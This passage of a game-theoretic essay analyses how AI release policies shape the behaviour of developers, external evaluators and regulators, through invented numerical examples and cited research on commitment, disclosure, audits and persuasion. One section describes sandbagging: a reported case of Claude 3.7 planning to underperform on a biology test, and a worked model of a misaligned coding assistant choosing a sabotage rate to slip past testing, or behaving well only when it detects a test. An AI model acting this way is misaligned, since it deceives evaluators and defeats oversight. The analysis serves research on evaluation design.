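*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the more hopeful result to most games with several leaders and followers. In these games, small errors in observing commitments leave at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation approximately unchanged. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* shows that this fails in a class of games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that other players can set at any level.

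Even a policy that nobody could misread takes time to study, and *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when observing the leader takes even a little effort, the effect can be as damaging to the value of commitment as noise. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. An evaluator that already knows what it will find has no reason to study the policy, and the developer, knowing this, has no reason to make it strict. The value of commitment returns if players make occasional mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that it can also survive among fully rational players, at least in contests, if the follower can choose how closely to look.

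### Vague wording and short records

Vague wording causes misreadings and also leaves the developer free to choose later. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) model this kind of partial commitment by letting a leader bind itself to a set of actions and pick one of them afterwards. If the sets are intervals that divide up the leader's options, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs under no commitment and full commitment.

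In the release game, suppose the developer binds itself to withhold after "a substantial share" of findings, which everyone takes to mean at least 20%. Once the evaluator has tested, the developer will withhold after exactly 20% of findings. The evaluator expects this and doesn't test, so the developer gets 8.8, the same as with no promise. If the phrase meant at least 50%, the evaluator would test and the developer would get 9.48. Outsiders should therefore judge a vague promise by the least that would satisfy it.

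Outsiders could also ignore the wording and judge the developer by its past actions. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower that estimates the leader's mixed strategy from a limited number of past actions. They find that the commitment that is best in theory usually does badly here, because it lies at the point where the follower would change its response, so a tiny error in the estimate can lead the follower to choose the response the leader doesn't want. In one of their examples, a commitment worth 0.5 to the leader under perfect observation is worth about nothing when the follower must estimate it, even from a long record.

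Suppose the evaluator in the release game looks at the last five findings and tests only if the developer withheld after at least a quarter of them, meaning two or more. A developer that withholds a quarter of the time has only a 37% chance of meeting that threshold, so its expected payoff from the next model falls from 9.64 to 9.11, slightly less than the 9.16 it would get by always withholding.

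Muthukumar and Sahai propose that the leader move some distance away from the line, giving up a little for a more reliable response. In this example the developer does best by withholding about 57% of the time, which gives it an 89% chance of a good enough record and an expected payoff of 9.36. The expected harm to the public falls to about 6, compared with 8 under the quarter promise with perfect observation. A short record can therefore make a self-interested developer more cautious than a perfectly observed promise would.

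All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the developer follows a fixed rule and only has to learn which one. If the developer might have changed its rule between findings, older cases are weaker evidence of the current rule.

A developer that always withholds after a finding doesn't have to worry about unlucky samples, because every case in its record looks the same. One release after a finding proves that it broke its promise, but only to outsiders who know about the finding. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers followers who can see only some aspects of a leader's behaviour, and the audience for a release policy is often in that position. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but outsiders without access to the test results can't tell a developer that has ignored every finding from one that has never had any.

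## How external evaluators respond to a release policy

So far, the evaluator in the release game has only decided whether to run a test of fixed quality, and it has always reported the result truthfully. Real evaluators also decide how hard to look, which dangers to look for and what to report. A release policy can influence all of these choices. Even if a developer's promise is strong enough to persuade an evaluator to run a test, the evaluator may still put little effort into the search.

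### How hard to look, and for what

Suppose the evaluator can choose how thorough its test is. Let *q* now be the probability that the test catches a dangerous model, and let the test cost 5*q*², so that each improvement costs more than the one before. Let *w* be the probability that a finding leads the developer to withhold a model it would otherwise have released. The rest of the release game is unchanged.

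The evaluator expects to prevent harm of 0.2 × 50 × *q* × *w*, or 10*qw*. Its payoff is 10*qw* − 5*q*², which is highest at *q* = *w*. If the evaluator thinks its findings have a 50% chance of stopping a release, it therefore runs a test that catches half of dangerous models.

| Chance that a finding stops the release | Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Developer | Evaluator | Harm to the public |
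|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No test | 8.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 25% | 25% | 9.75 | 0.31 | 9.38 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.6 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 9 | 5 | 0 |

If *w*, the chance that the developer acts on a finding, falls from 100% to 50%, the harm averted falls to a quarter, because the evaluator makes half as many findings and the developer ignores half of those. This assumes a perfect test, which nobody has, to keep the arithmetic simple. The evaluator responds to its own estimate of *w*, so vague wording in a policy can reduce the evaluator's effort before there is any model to test.

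As before, the developer does best with the weakest promise that gets it a test. If customers paid in proportion to the test's thoroughness (*q* instead of a fixed 1), the developer's payoff would be 8.8 + *w* − 0.8*w*², and the developer would choose to withhold after 62.5% of findings. But customers would have to know how thorough the test was, and most can see only that a test took place.

The same reasoning determines what the evaluator looks for. Suppose danger comes in two equally common kinds, and a search for either kind costs 2.5 times the square of its chance of success. The evaluator then does best when each search's chance of success equals the chance that a finding of that kind will stop the release. If the policy covers biological weapons but not manipulation, the evaluator puts all its effort into biological weapons. A finding also changes nothing if the developer already knew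 of the danger and had decided what to do about it, so an evaluator achieves more by searching where the developer's own staff haven't looked.

### Fees, publication and access

Evaluators have reasons to test other than stopping a release, the simplest being a fixed fee. If the developer pays the evaluator 3 for a test, the evaluator accepts even when it expects the developer to ignore every finding. But the fee doesn't depend on how thoroughly it tests, so the evaluator's optimal effort is still *q* = *w*. When *w* is zero, the evaluator does as little as the contract allows.

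Publication affects effort directly. Suppose publishing a finding is worth 10 to the evaluator, because it builds reputation or helps other people prepare. This adds 0.2 × 10 × *q* to the evaluator's payoff and raises the best effort to *w* + 0.2. The evaluator now has some reason to look for dangers, including ones the policy doesn't mention, even if the developer never listens.

The prospect of continued access can raise or lower the evaluator's effort. If the developer would end the relationship after a finding, and future access is worth 10, the evaluator's optimal effort falls to *w* − 0.2, and it doesn't look at all when *w* is 20% or less. If the developer instead drops evaluators for sloppy work, they have a reason to look harder. A fee can make the decision to test independent of the policy, and publication can guarantee a minimum of effort, but beyond that minimum the evaluator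 still looks harder when it expects its findings to count.

Research and publication seem to have motivated an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what such reviews are worth and how to do them well. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Their only contact with DeepMind was some clarification of its main claim at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a late draft. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. Either way, their review could hardly have affected that decision, because it appeared in April 2026, ten months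 after the model card they cite.

DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that this model lacked at least one of them. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind had not defined severe harm. They also doubted its premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. That was an accident, so it is little evidence of how a scheming model would behave, but it shows that ordinary controls can let through a single disastrous change. The reviewers judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

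An evaluator that depends on the companies it tests for income may come to serve their interests, which economists call capture. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market with six AI companies, their customers and funders, a regulator and an evaluator. In one variant, the evaluator is a business that charges companies for every version of a model they submit, counts only their best result, and gives paying companies early hints about how new tests will be scored.

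Dave and colleagues ran this variant 30 times with companies that followed fixed rules, but only twice with language models making strategic decisions. In the rule-based runs, capture raised an index of market concentration by 0.041, which could easily be chance. In the two language-model runs, capture lowered the index by 0.029, and in both, published scores moved slightly further from what customers actually got. Two runs are too few to establish any of this, and Dave and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

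Part of the mechanism is clear without simulation. Test scores are partly luck, so a company that submits many versions of a model and publishes the best score will make the model look better than it is. Dave and colleagues cite the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4.

### What the evaluator reports

A developer that promises to withhold its model whenever the evaluator reports danger gives the evaluator a veto. In the release game, the evaluator would use it every time if nobody could check its report. The original test catches 80% of dangerous models. After a clean result, there is still a 1 in 21 chance that the model is dangerous, so releasing it would cause expected harm of about 2.4. The evaluator's payoff includes this harm but not the value of the release, so the evaluator does better by reporting danger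 whatever the result, and it might not run the test at all.

The developer would then never release anything. It would get at most 1, the amount customers pay for a test, compared with 8.8 if it had promised nothing. A developer that foresees this won't give a veto to an evaluator with such one-sided goals.

A penalty of at least 2.5 for blocking a safe model, perhaps in lost reputation, is enough to make the evaluator report a clean result truthfully. However, someone has to discover the mistake, and a model that the developer withheld can't be shown to be harmless in use. Evaluators may therefore find it safer to be too cautious than too lenient, because people notice when a model that an evaluator cleared causes harm.

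Dependence on the developer has the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluator has found danger, but reporting it would end its access to future models. If the developer acts on the report, this averts harm of 50*w*. If the developer always acts on such reports, the evaluator stays silent only if access is worth more than 50 to it. If the developer acts on one report in ten, access worth more than 5 is enough to keep it silent. A firm promise therefore makes a dependent evaluator more honest as well as more thorough. An outsider who suspects an evaluator of both excessive caution and dependence can't assume that the two cancel out, since either could be stronger.

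Requiring verifiable evidence does much more to stop an evaluator from overstating danger than from hiding it. Suppose the developer must withhold the model only if the evaluator produces something others can reproduce, such as a conversation in which the model gives working instructions for an attack. The evaluator can then no longer invent a danger, but it can still exaggerate a real one or keep the evidence to itself. An agreement to publish every test it ran, with the results, would make hiding evidence harder, and so would a second evaluator who might find the same thing.

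A clean result is harder to verify because an evaluator can prove that it tried certain attacks and that they failed, but not that no attack would have worked. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar objection to DeepMind's safety case, in which DeepMind tested behaviour on specific tasks but concluded that dangerous abilities were absent.

### When the evaluator moves first

The evaluator can also be the leader, announcing how it will test before the developer decides what kind of model to build in response. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this game for an evaluator that wants models to do well on everything that matters to society but has tests for only some of it. The developer wants a high score and may know of problems that the evaluator has never thought of.

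Suppose a developer divides one unit of safety work among four equally important dangers, and an amount *e* of work on a danger gives the model a safety score of √*e* for that danger. The evaluator has tests for only two of the dangers. If it publishes the tests, the developer puts half of its work into each of those two dangers. The model scores 0.71 on them and 0 on the others, an average of 0.35.

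Suppose the evaluator keeps its tests private and says only that it will pick one at random. A developer that thinks all four dangers are equally likely to be tested does best by dividing its work equally, and the model scores 0.5 on each. The evaluator gets protection against two dangers it can't test for, because the developer doesn't know which tests the evaluator lacks.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed published test set can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves anything out. The developer's best response depends only on the published tests, so one can always construct an important omitted task that the developer has neglected. This is a worst-case result, and a published set might do quite well where work on the tested dangers also helps against the others. Random private tests broaden the developer's effort only if the developer thinks they might include something outside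 the evaluator's collection.

Their main result limits how much the evaluator can lose if it grades the model on one randomly chosen private task. Let μ be the true importance of each task, written as probabilities, and let π̃ be the developer's belief about which task will come up. The total variation distance TV(μ, π̃) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. It is 0 if they agree everywhere and 1 if they have no task in common. Let *B* be the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any single task. Then

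evaluator's loss ≤ 4*B* · TV(μ, π̃).

The developer builds the model with the best average score under π̃, while the evaluator cares about the average under μ. The proof shows that, for any model, these two averages differ by at most 2*B* · TV. The difference can make the model that is best under μ look worse to the developer and the model it builds look better, so the built model's average under μ falls short of the best by at most twice this bound, or 4*B* · TV.

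The bound is loose. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the formula gives no useful guarantee once the distance is above 0.25. In the example with four dangers, a developer that learns which two tests exist has a belief 0.5 away from the truth. The formula gives a bound of 2, but the actual loss is 0.15.

Private tests also leak. If the evaluator runs *k* tests in each round and the developer sees them afterwards, the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues show that for a developer that starts with the right beliefs about |*F*| possible tasks, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

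4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + |*F*|).

With 400 possible tasks and eight tests a round, this guarantee becomes meaningless after 17 rounds. With one test a round it lasts for 133 rounds, but a score based on a single test is very noisy. The evaluator can counteract the leak by continually adding tests for whatever it has been missing, for example by following up users' complaints. If it replaces a tenth of its test mix each round, only about 12% of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus some error from imperfect corrections.

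Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public set of exam questions, and an evaluator that could test only four of eight skills. With random private tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tests of its own came close to the best possible result. With published tests, the developer fell short no matter how many the evaluator published. In this simulation, leakage caused losses well under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

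This suggests that a release policy should state publicly which abilities count as dangerous, while the evaluator keeps the specific questions private. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find it harder to check a private test. The private questions must also measure the right thing. When Dave and colleagues switched 13 simulated benchmarks from public to private, scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on ten and further from it on three. The private version of a clinical reasoning test, for example, gave more credit for general reasoning, which the models were already good at, and less for medical knowledge.

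### Announced and unannounced inspections

Some promises concern conduct that continues after a release, such as keeping safeguards switched on. An evaluator can't watch all the time, so it has to decide how often to inspect. Suppose the developer gains 4 by quietly breaking such a promise, but faces a penalty of 8 if an inspector catches it. The evaluator loses 2 whenever it inspects and 10 if a breach goes undetected. An inspection always detects a breach in time to prevent the harm.

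| | Evaluator inspects | Evaluator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Developer breaks the promise | −4, −2 | 4, −10 |

If neither side knows what the other will do, both randomize in the only equilibrium. The evaluator inspects half the time, which leaves the developer indifferent between complying and cheating. The developer cheats 20% of the time, which leaves the evaluator indifferent about inspecting, with an average loss of 2. Doubling the penalty to 16 halves the inspection rate but doesn't reduce cheating, because how often the developer cheats depends only on the evaluator's payoffs.

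If the evaluator instead announces and binds itself to an inspection rate just above one half, the developer loses by cheating and therefore complies. There are no breaches, and the evaluator's average loss falls from 2 to about 1. A penalty of 16 is now useful, because inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time is enough to make the developer comply.

The announced rate is time-inconsistent, as the developer's promise to withhold was, because once the evaluator expects the developer to comply, it loses 2 on each inspection. An evaluator that wants to rely on an announced rate needs a way to bind itself too, such as a public record of its inspections.

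In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study announced audits of people who may lie to get a payment, such as applicants for a benefit limited to those with few assets. The expected gain from lying is zero when the probability of an audit equals the payment divided by the penalty for being caught. The same formula gives 4/8, or one half, in the inspection example. Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent between two actions choose the one that is worse for the auditor, so the auditor has to audit slightly more often than such a threshold. Some of their games therefore have no exact best policy, because the margin above the threshold can always be made smaller.

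An expert who can adjust inspections when something looks wrong might do better than one who must inspect at a fixed rate. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, compare rule-based and judgement-based oversight in a model of financial auditing. An overseer, who loses money if an auditor approves a bad project, checks some of the auditor's clean reports. In the rule-based system, the overseer has no private information and sets the amount of checking in advance. In the judgement-based system, the overseer decides how much to check after receiving a private signal about the project.

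If an overseer waits for the auditor's report before deciding whether to check it, and has no useful signal of which reports are wrong, it checks too little because most clean reports are correct. The auditor then makes less effort. Committing to a checking policy in advance avoids this. With a good signal, an overseer who decides afterwards can concentrate on the bad cases, which saves money and also deters careless work. Gao and colleagues prove that deciding afterwards is better for the overseer only if the signal is informative enough.

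With one convenient choice of values in the equations, the overseer detects 24% of the auditor's wrongly approved projects when it judges without a signal, 29% when it commits to a rule, and 50% when it judges with perfect information. Higher checking costs favour the rule. By analogy, an AI evaluator with deep access to a company might reasonably decide for itself where to look, while one that sees little beyond published documents would probably do better with a fixed schedule.

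### A model that knows the threshold

The tested model may also respond to the policy. AI developers train their models on much of the internet, where release policies are published, so a model could learn which result would prevent its deployment. A model able to score 70% on a dangerous-knowledge test could deliberately score 49% if it had learned that developers withhold models scoring above 50%. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

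*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example of a model reasoning strategically about a test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading in documentation that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers to stay below 50%. It then suspected that the real test was whether it would cheat, and submitted correct answers. It apparently didn't realise that people would read its reasoning, and later models may be less open.

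Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to work out what a model might do if it acted as if it wanted to cause harm after deployment. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if it never writes deliberately insecure code in a test. At the start, there is an even chance that the model is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to sabotage its work.

If a misaligned model sabotaged 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances, it would almost certainly fail the evaluation. If the evaluation found no sabotage, the odds that the model was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

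A strategic model would choose its rate of sabotage to suit the rule. Suppose it can't tell tests from real tasks and can't remember whether it has already been tested, which game theorists call imperfect recall. It must then use the same probability of sabotage, *p*, everywhere. If it cares only about successful sabotage, it maximises

(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*,

the chance of passing every test multiplied by the expected number of sabotaged tasks after deployment. The best choice is *p* = 1/1001, or about one task in a thousand. The model then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it sabotages about ten tasks. After a clean run, the probability that the model is misaligned is still 27%.

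If the company doubled the number of tests and the model knew this, the model would halve its rate of sabotage. Its chance of passing would stay at about 37%, but it would sabotage only about five tasks. Testing therefore restrains a strategic model even when the tests don't catch it. In this game, if honest work on a task is worth even a thousandth of what sabotage is worth to the model, it never sabotages anything, because the risk of losing deployment is too great.

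These results change if the model can recognise a test. A model that can always detect when the company is testing it behaves perfectly until deployment and then pursues its own goals, so the tests provide no evidence about its later behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that only sometimes gets a clear sign of whether it is in a test or in real use. If such signs are common in real use, the model can behave well until it gets one, and more tests won't catch it. If they are common in tests but rare in real use, the absence of a sign suggests that the task is real. The model may then misbehave in a test realistic enough to give no sign, and more tests of that quality would help.

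Evaluators must also be able to tell sabotage from honest mistakes. If the model can do damage that looks like a mistake, it will do that rather than sabotage openly or work honestly, and it will pass the evaluation.

A model can also use an announced rule to work out how careful it has to be. In the coding example, a model that expected only 100 tests would sabotage about 1% of its tasks and almost certainly fail the actual 1,000. Keeping the number of tests secret could therefore catch models that would pass if the number were published, but secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check that the company had run as many tests as it promised.

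## How regulators respond to promised tests and disclosures

A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model often has little evidence except what the developer provides. How much the regulator can learn depends on whether the developer can say anything it likes, has to prove its claims, or chooses the test.

Suppose that 60% of new models are safe and that a regulator can block releases. The regulator's payoff is 1 for approving a safe model, −4 for approving a dangerous one and 0 for refusing. If it thinks a model is safe with probability μ, its expected payoff from approving is μ − 4(1 − μ), so it approves only if μ is at least 80%. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. These numbers are again invented and are separate from those of the release game.

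### Claims, proofs and tests

If the developer can only assert that its model is safe, the regulator never approves the model. The developer would say whatever would win approval, regardless of what it knew, so the regulator would still put the probability of safety at 60% and refuse.

Now suppose the developer has a test result that shows for certain whether the model is safe, and the regulator knows this. The developer can show or withhold the result but can't forge it. A developer with a good result shows it and gets approval. A developer that shows nothing must have a bad result, so the regulator refuses approval. The regulator therefore approves the 60% of models that are safe.

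Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, developed this argument for results with many grades. Suppose a regulator sets precautions to match its best guess of a model's risk, and the developer wants them as light as possible. The test result can be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, all equally likely. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would guess 50, so developers with results of 10 and 30 would do better by disclosing them. The regulator would then guess 70 for those that stayed silent, the average of 50, 70 and 90, so a developer with a result of 50 would disclose too. That would raise the guess to 80, so a developer with 70 would also disclose, and only developers with 90 would stay silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

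A developer can do better if it designs the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who commits in advance to how evidence will be produced and reported. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 30% and convicts if that probability rises to 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report whatever the investigation finds. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

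The AI developer's problem has the same structure. Let its test pass every safe model and a share *d* of dangerous ones. A model that passes is safe with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*d*),

which is at least 80% as long as *d* is no more than 37.5%. With *d* at that limit, the regulator approves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 75% of models. No test can get more through. The regulator's beliefs after the test must average out to the 60% it started with, and it must be at least 80% confident each time it approves, so the share it approves can't exceed 0.6/0.8.

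Dangerous models can pass a test without the developer doing anything that looks dishonest. If danger comes in eight equally common kinds, a test that perfectly detects five of them still passes 37.5% of dangerous models.

| What the regulator has | Models approved | Dangerous models approved, as a share of all models | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | 0% | 0% | 0 |
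| A conclusive result that the developer is known to hold | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |
| A test of the developer's design | 75% | 15% | 0 |

The regulator's payoff from the third arrangement is 0.6 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0, exactly what it would get by refusing every model unseen. A pass leaves it indifferent between approving and refusing, and a failure only confirms the refusal it would have chosen anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is no accident. If the regulator strictly preferred to approve after a pass, the developer could loosen the test a little, pass more dangerous models and still get its approval. (As in the release game, it makes almost no difference how the regulator breaks ties.)

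A law that made developers publish every result, but left them free to choose the tests, wouldn't help this regulator. In a variant that Kamenica and Gentzkow consider, the sender chooses the test in public, sees the result in private, and may conceal it but not falsify it. The possible outcomes are the same as when the sender has to report everything. The sender discloses the result anyway because of unravelling, but the result still comes from a weak test.

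### When silence is not an admission

Unravelling requires the regulator to know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden if the sender might have nothing to disclose. Suppose half of the developers in the precautions example never ran the test. Developers with results of 70 and 90 can then stay silent and look untested. The regulator's best guess for a silent developer is 59. The developer at 50 still discloses its result, because silence would bring heavier precautions, but those at 70 and 90 get lighter precautions than they should.

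Claiming to have no test results doesn't help a developer if the regulator refuses untested models, as the one in the approval example does. But if 90% of models were safe, the same regulator would approve an untested model. If half the developers had results, a silent developer's model would still be safe with probability 82%, and the regulator would approve it. Developers with bad results would therefore say nothing. If 60% of developers had results, the probability would fall to 78%, and the regulator would refuse a silent developer's model. A regulator that approves by default also gives developers a reason not to test, because a test could only endanger an approval they would otherwise get.

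A release policy can be useful to regulators even if it doesn't specify what the developer will do with a finding. If a developer promises in its policy to run a named test before every release but later shows no result, it either got a bad result or broke its promise, and neither should reassure a regulator.

Disclosure also proves only what the test recorded. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well when secrecy is the obstacle, as with a commercial sentencing tool whose statistics any trained reviewer could check, but much less well when a model detects the evaluation and changes its behaviour, as a sandbagging model does. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, based on his own ratings of six oversight arrangements. In the approval example, though, even an honest developer's proof won't raise the regulator's confidence to 80% if dangerous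 models can fake a good result often enough.

### Reruns, interference and short records

A developer could also repeat a test until it gets a pass. Suppose each run passes a dangerous model 37.5% of the time by luck, and the developer secretly runs the test twice and shows the better result. A dangerous model then passes 61% of the time. A model that passes is only 71% likely to be safe, so a regulator that expects this refuses. The developer can fix this by announcing a harder test that passes only 21% of dangerous models on each run, because two runs bring the total back to 37.5%. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. The sender's test can be very different from the one a committed sender would choose, but the receiver can end up with the same beliefs because it allows for the sender's selection.

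The regulator can make this allowance only if it knows how often developers rerun tests. Suppose half of them run the test once and half run it twice, and the regulator can't tell which is which. The loosest test it will accept passes 27.5% of dangerous models per run. Developers that run the test once are then approved 71% of the time and those that rerun it 79%, so honest developers are approved less often because others rerun the test. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), enough uncertainty about the type of the sender (here, the developer) keeps the sender from getting its full commitment payoff in many settings.

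Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a partial remedy from medicine. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the American regulator in advance. Registering AI tests would expose hidden reruns and abandoned tests, but it wouldn't strengthen a weak test unless the regulator could also object to the design.

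A developer might instead interfere with the test it announced. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, suppose that an institution reports the true result with probability χ and otherwise reports whatever the sender wants. The receiver can't tell which has happened. In the approval example, a developer that can choose the report always chooses a pass, so dangerous models pass with probability

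χ*d* + (1 − χ).

The regulator approves a model reported as passing only if at most 37.5% of dangerous models get that report. If χ, the probability that the report comes from the announced test, is 80%, the developer has to announce a stricter test, which passes 22% of dangerous models, and it still gets approval 75% of the time. If χ is 62.5%, the announced test must catch every dangerous model. Below that, no test is strict enough, and the approval rate drops from 75% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust, and prove that one can occur whenever the sender would rather the receiver didn't know some fact. The collapse doesn't hurt the regulator, whose payoff was already 0, but developers can no longer get safe models approved.

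Moderate distrust can help an audience that has a middle option. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest, and the firm can invest heavily, a little or not at all. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report that never reveals the state of the economy for certain, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two times in three, good news from a vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest heavily. The leader's best choice is then a fully revealing report, which raises the firm's expected profit to 1/3. A regulator that could permit a limited release as well as a full one might similarly benefit from doubting the developer a little.

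Regulators may also see the results without seeing the test. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the receiver observes only how often each message occurs, so the sender can secretly switch to any test that produces the same frequencies. Suppose dangerous models are worth more to the developer than safe ones, perhaps because they are the most capable. The developer could pass every dangerous model and just enough safe ones to keep the pass rate at 75%. Only 47% of the models that passed would then be safe. A regulator that anticipates this refuses every model, so publishing the pass rate alone isn't enough to win approval.

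A regulator could learn about the test from experience, if it eventually finds out which approved models were safe. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) bound how much the sender loses when the receiver has to learn this way. The bound is larger when the test produces many signals, and when those signals leave the receiver close to changing its mind. The second condition applies to the developer's favourite test, because a pass leaves the regulator exactly at its 80% threshold.

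Suppose the regulator approves only if at least eight of the last ten models to pass turned out to be safe. With the test that passes 37.5% of dangerous models, the record meets this standard 68% of the time, and the overall approval rate falls from 75% to 51%. The developer now does best with a much stricter test, which passes about 11% of dangerous models and has an approval rate of 63%. The regulator's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.4. A short record leads the developer to choose a stricter test, just as it led the developer in the release game to withhold more often.

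### When the regulator sets the standard

The regulator can avoid a payoff of 0 by choosing the test instead of letting the developer choose it. If it could require a perfect test, its payoff would be 0.6, but even the imperfect test from the release game is much better for it than the developer's test.

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Models approved | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
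| Developer designs the test; regulator needs 80% confidence | 37.5% | 75% | 0 |
| Regulator requires a test that catches 80% of dangerous models | 20% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Developer designs the test; regulator binds itself to need 90% confidence | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| Regulator requires a perfect test | 0% | 60% | 0.6 |

A test the regulator chooses is useful only if it catches enough dangerous models. If it caught fewer than 62.5% of them, a model that passed would have less than an 80% chance of being safe, and the regulator would refuse every model. Regulators may also know less than developers about where to look for dangers, and publishing a test draws safety work away from whatever the test omits.

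The third rule in the table avoids some of these problems because the developer still designs the test, which must raise the regulator's confidence to 90%. But the rule is time-inconsistent, because a regulator shown a test that raises its confidence only to 85% would rather approve the model than refuse it. A developer that expects this has no reason to produce the better test. The stricter standard therefore works only if something holds the regulator to it, such as a statute or a court that would overturn a lenient approval.

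### Policies that take the place of laws

In the cases so far, the regulator has had legal power to block a release. Where it lacks that power, a published policy can affect whether it ever gets it.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies can restrain themselves to pre-empt political action. Campaigning for a law is costly, so people won't do it if companies already behave well enough. As evidence, they show that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

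Suppose AI models cause the public harm of 10 if nobody restrains the developers, and harm of 2 under a strict law. The public must spend 3 in time, money and political effort to get the law passed, so its total loss with the law is 5. If developers adopt a voluntary standard that reduces harm to 5, a law would avert only 3 more, which is no more than the public would spend to pass it. Nobody campaigns for the law, so the public still loses 5 and the developers avoid the stricter rules.

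Here the threat of a law leaves the public much better off than no threat would, but no better off than the law itself would. The developers offer just enough to remove the reason to legislate, as the developer with its own test offered just enough evidence to get approval. The public would be better off with these offers than with legislation if the law would have been clumsy, or if the developers were unsure how much it would take to prevent a campaign and offered more to be safe.

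Pre-emption harms the public when the voluntary standard is weaker than people believe. If they think it reduces harm to 5 but it reduces harm only to 9, they give up a law that would have left them 4 better off. Pre-emption can also harm the public when the standard doesn't last. If a developer weakened its policy, the campaign would in principle revive, but by then public attention may have moved on, and the burden of passing the law may be 9 instead of 3. In that case the law would not be passed, because it would avert harm of at most 8.

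*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. These results give some reason to worry that people will accept voluntary measures that are too weak. People have decades of experience with both voluntary and legal controls on pollution. Judging whether an AI release policy is adequate is harder, so I expect the effect to be at least as strong for AI. But only some AI developers have published policies, which should weaken it.

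Published policies may also make laws more likely. A legislator who wants to regulate dangerous models has to define them, choose thresholds and say what developers must do when a model crosses one, and published policies supply a first draft of these rules. They also make it difficult for a developer to claim that the requirements are impossible to meet, and a developer that already meets them has less to lose from a law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

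The two arguments are compatible. In the example, suppose the policies reduce the cost of passing a law from 3 to 1. A voluntary standard that leaves harm of 5 no longer prevents a campaign, because a law would reduce the harm by 3 at a cost of 1. Developers must either tighten the standard until it leaves harm of at most 3 or accept the law. The public's total loss is then 3 in both cases, instead of 5. Whether a policy does more to reassure people or to make legislating easier depends partly on how precise it is. A vague policy reassures people but gives legislators little to copy, while precise definitions and thresholds help legislators even if the developer hoped to avoid a law.

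Copying has a risk of its own, because a law based on what developers already do may set a very low standard.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

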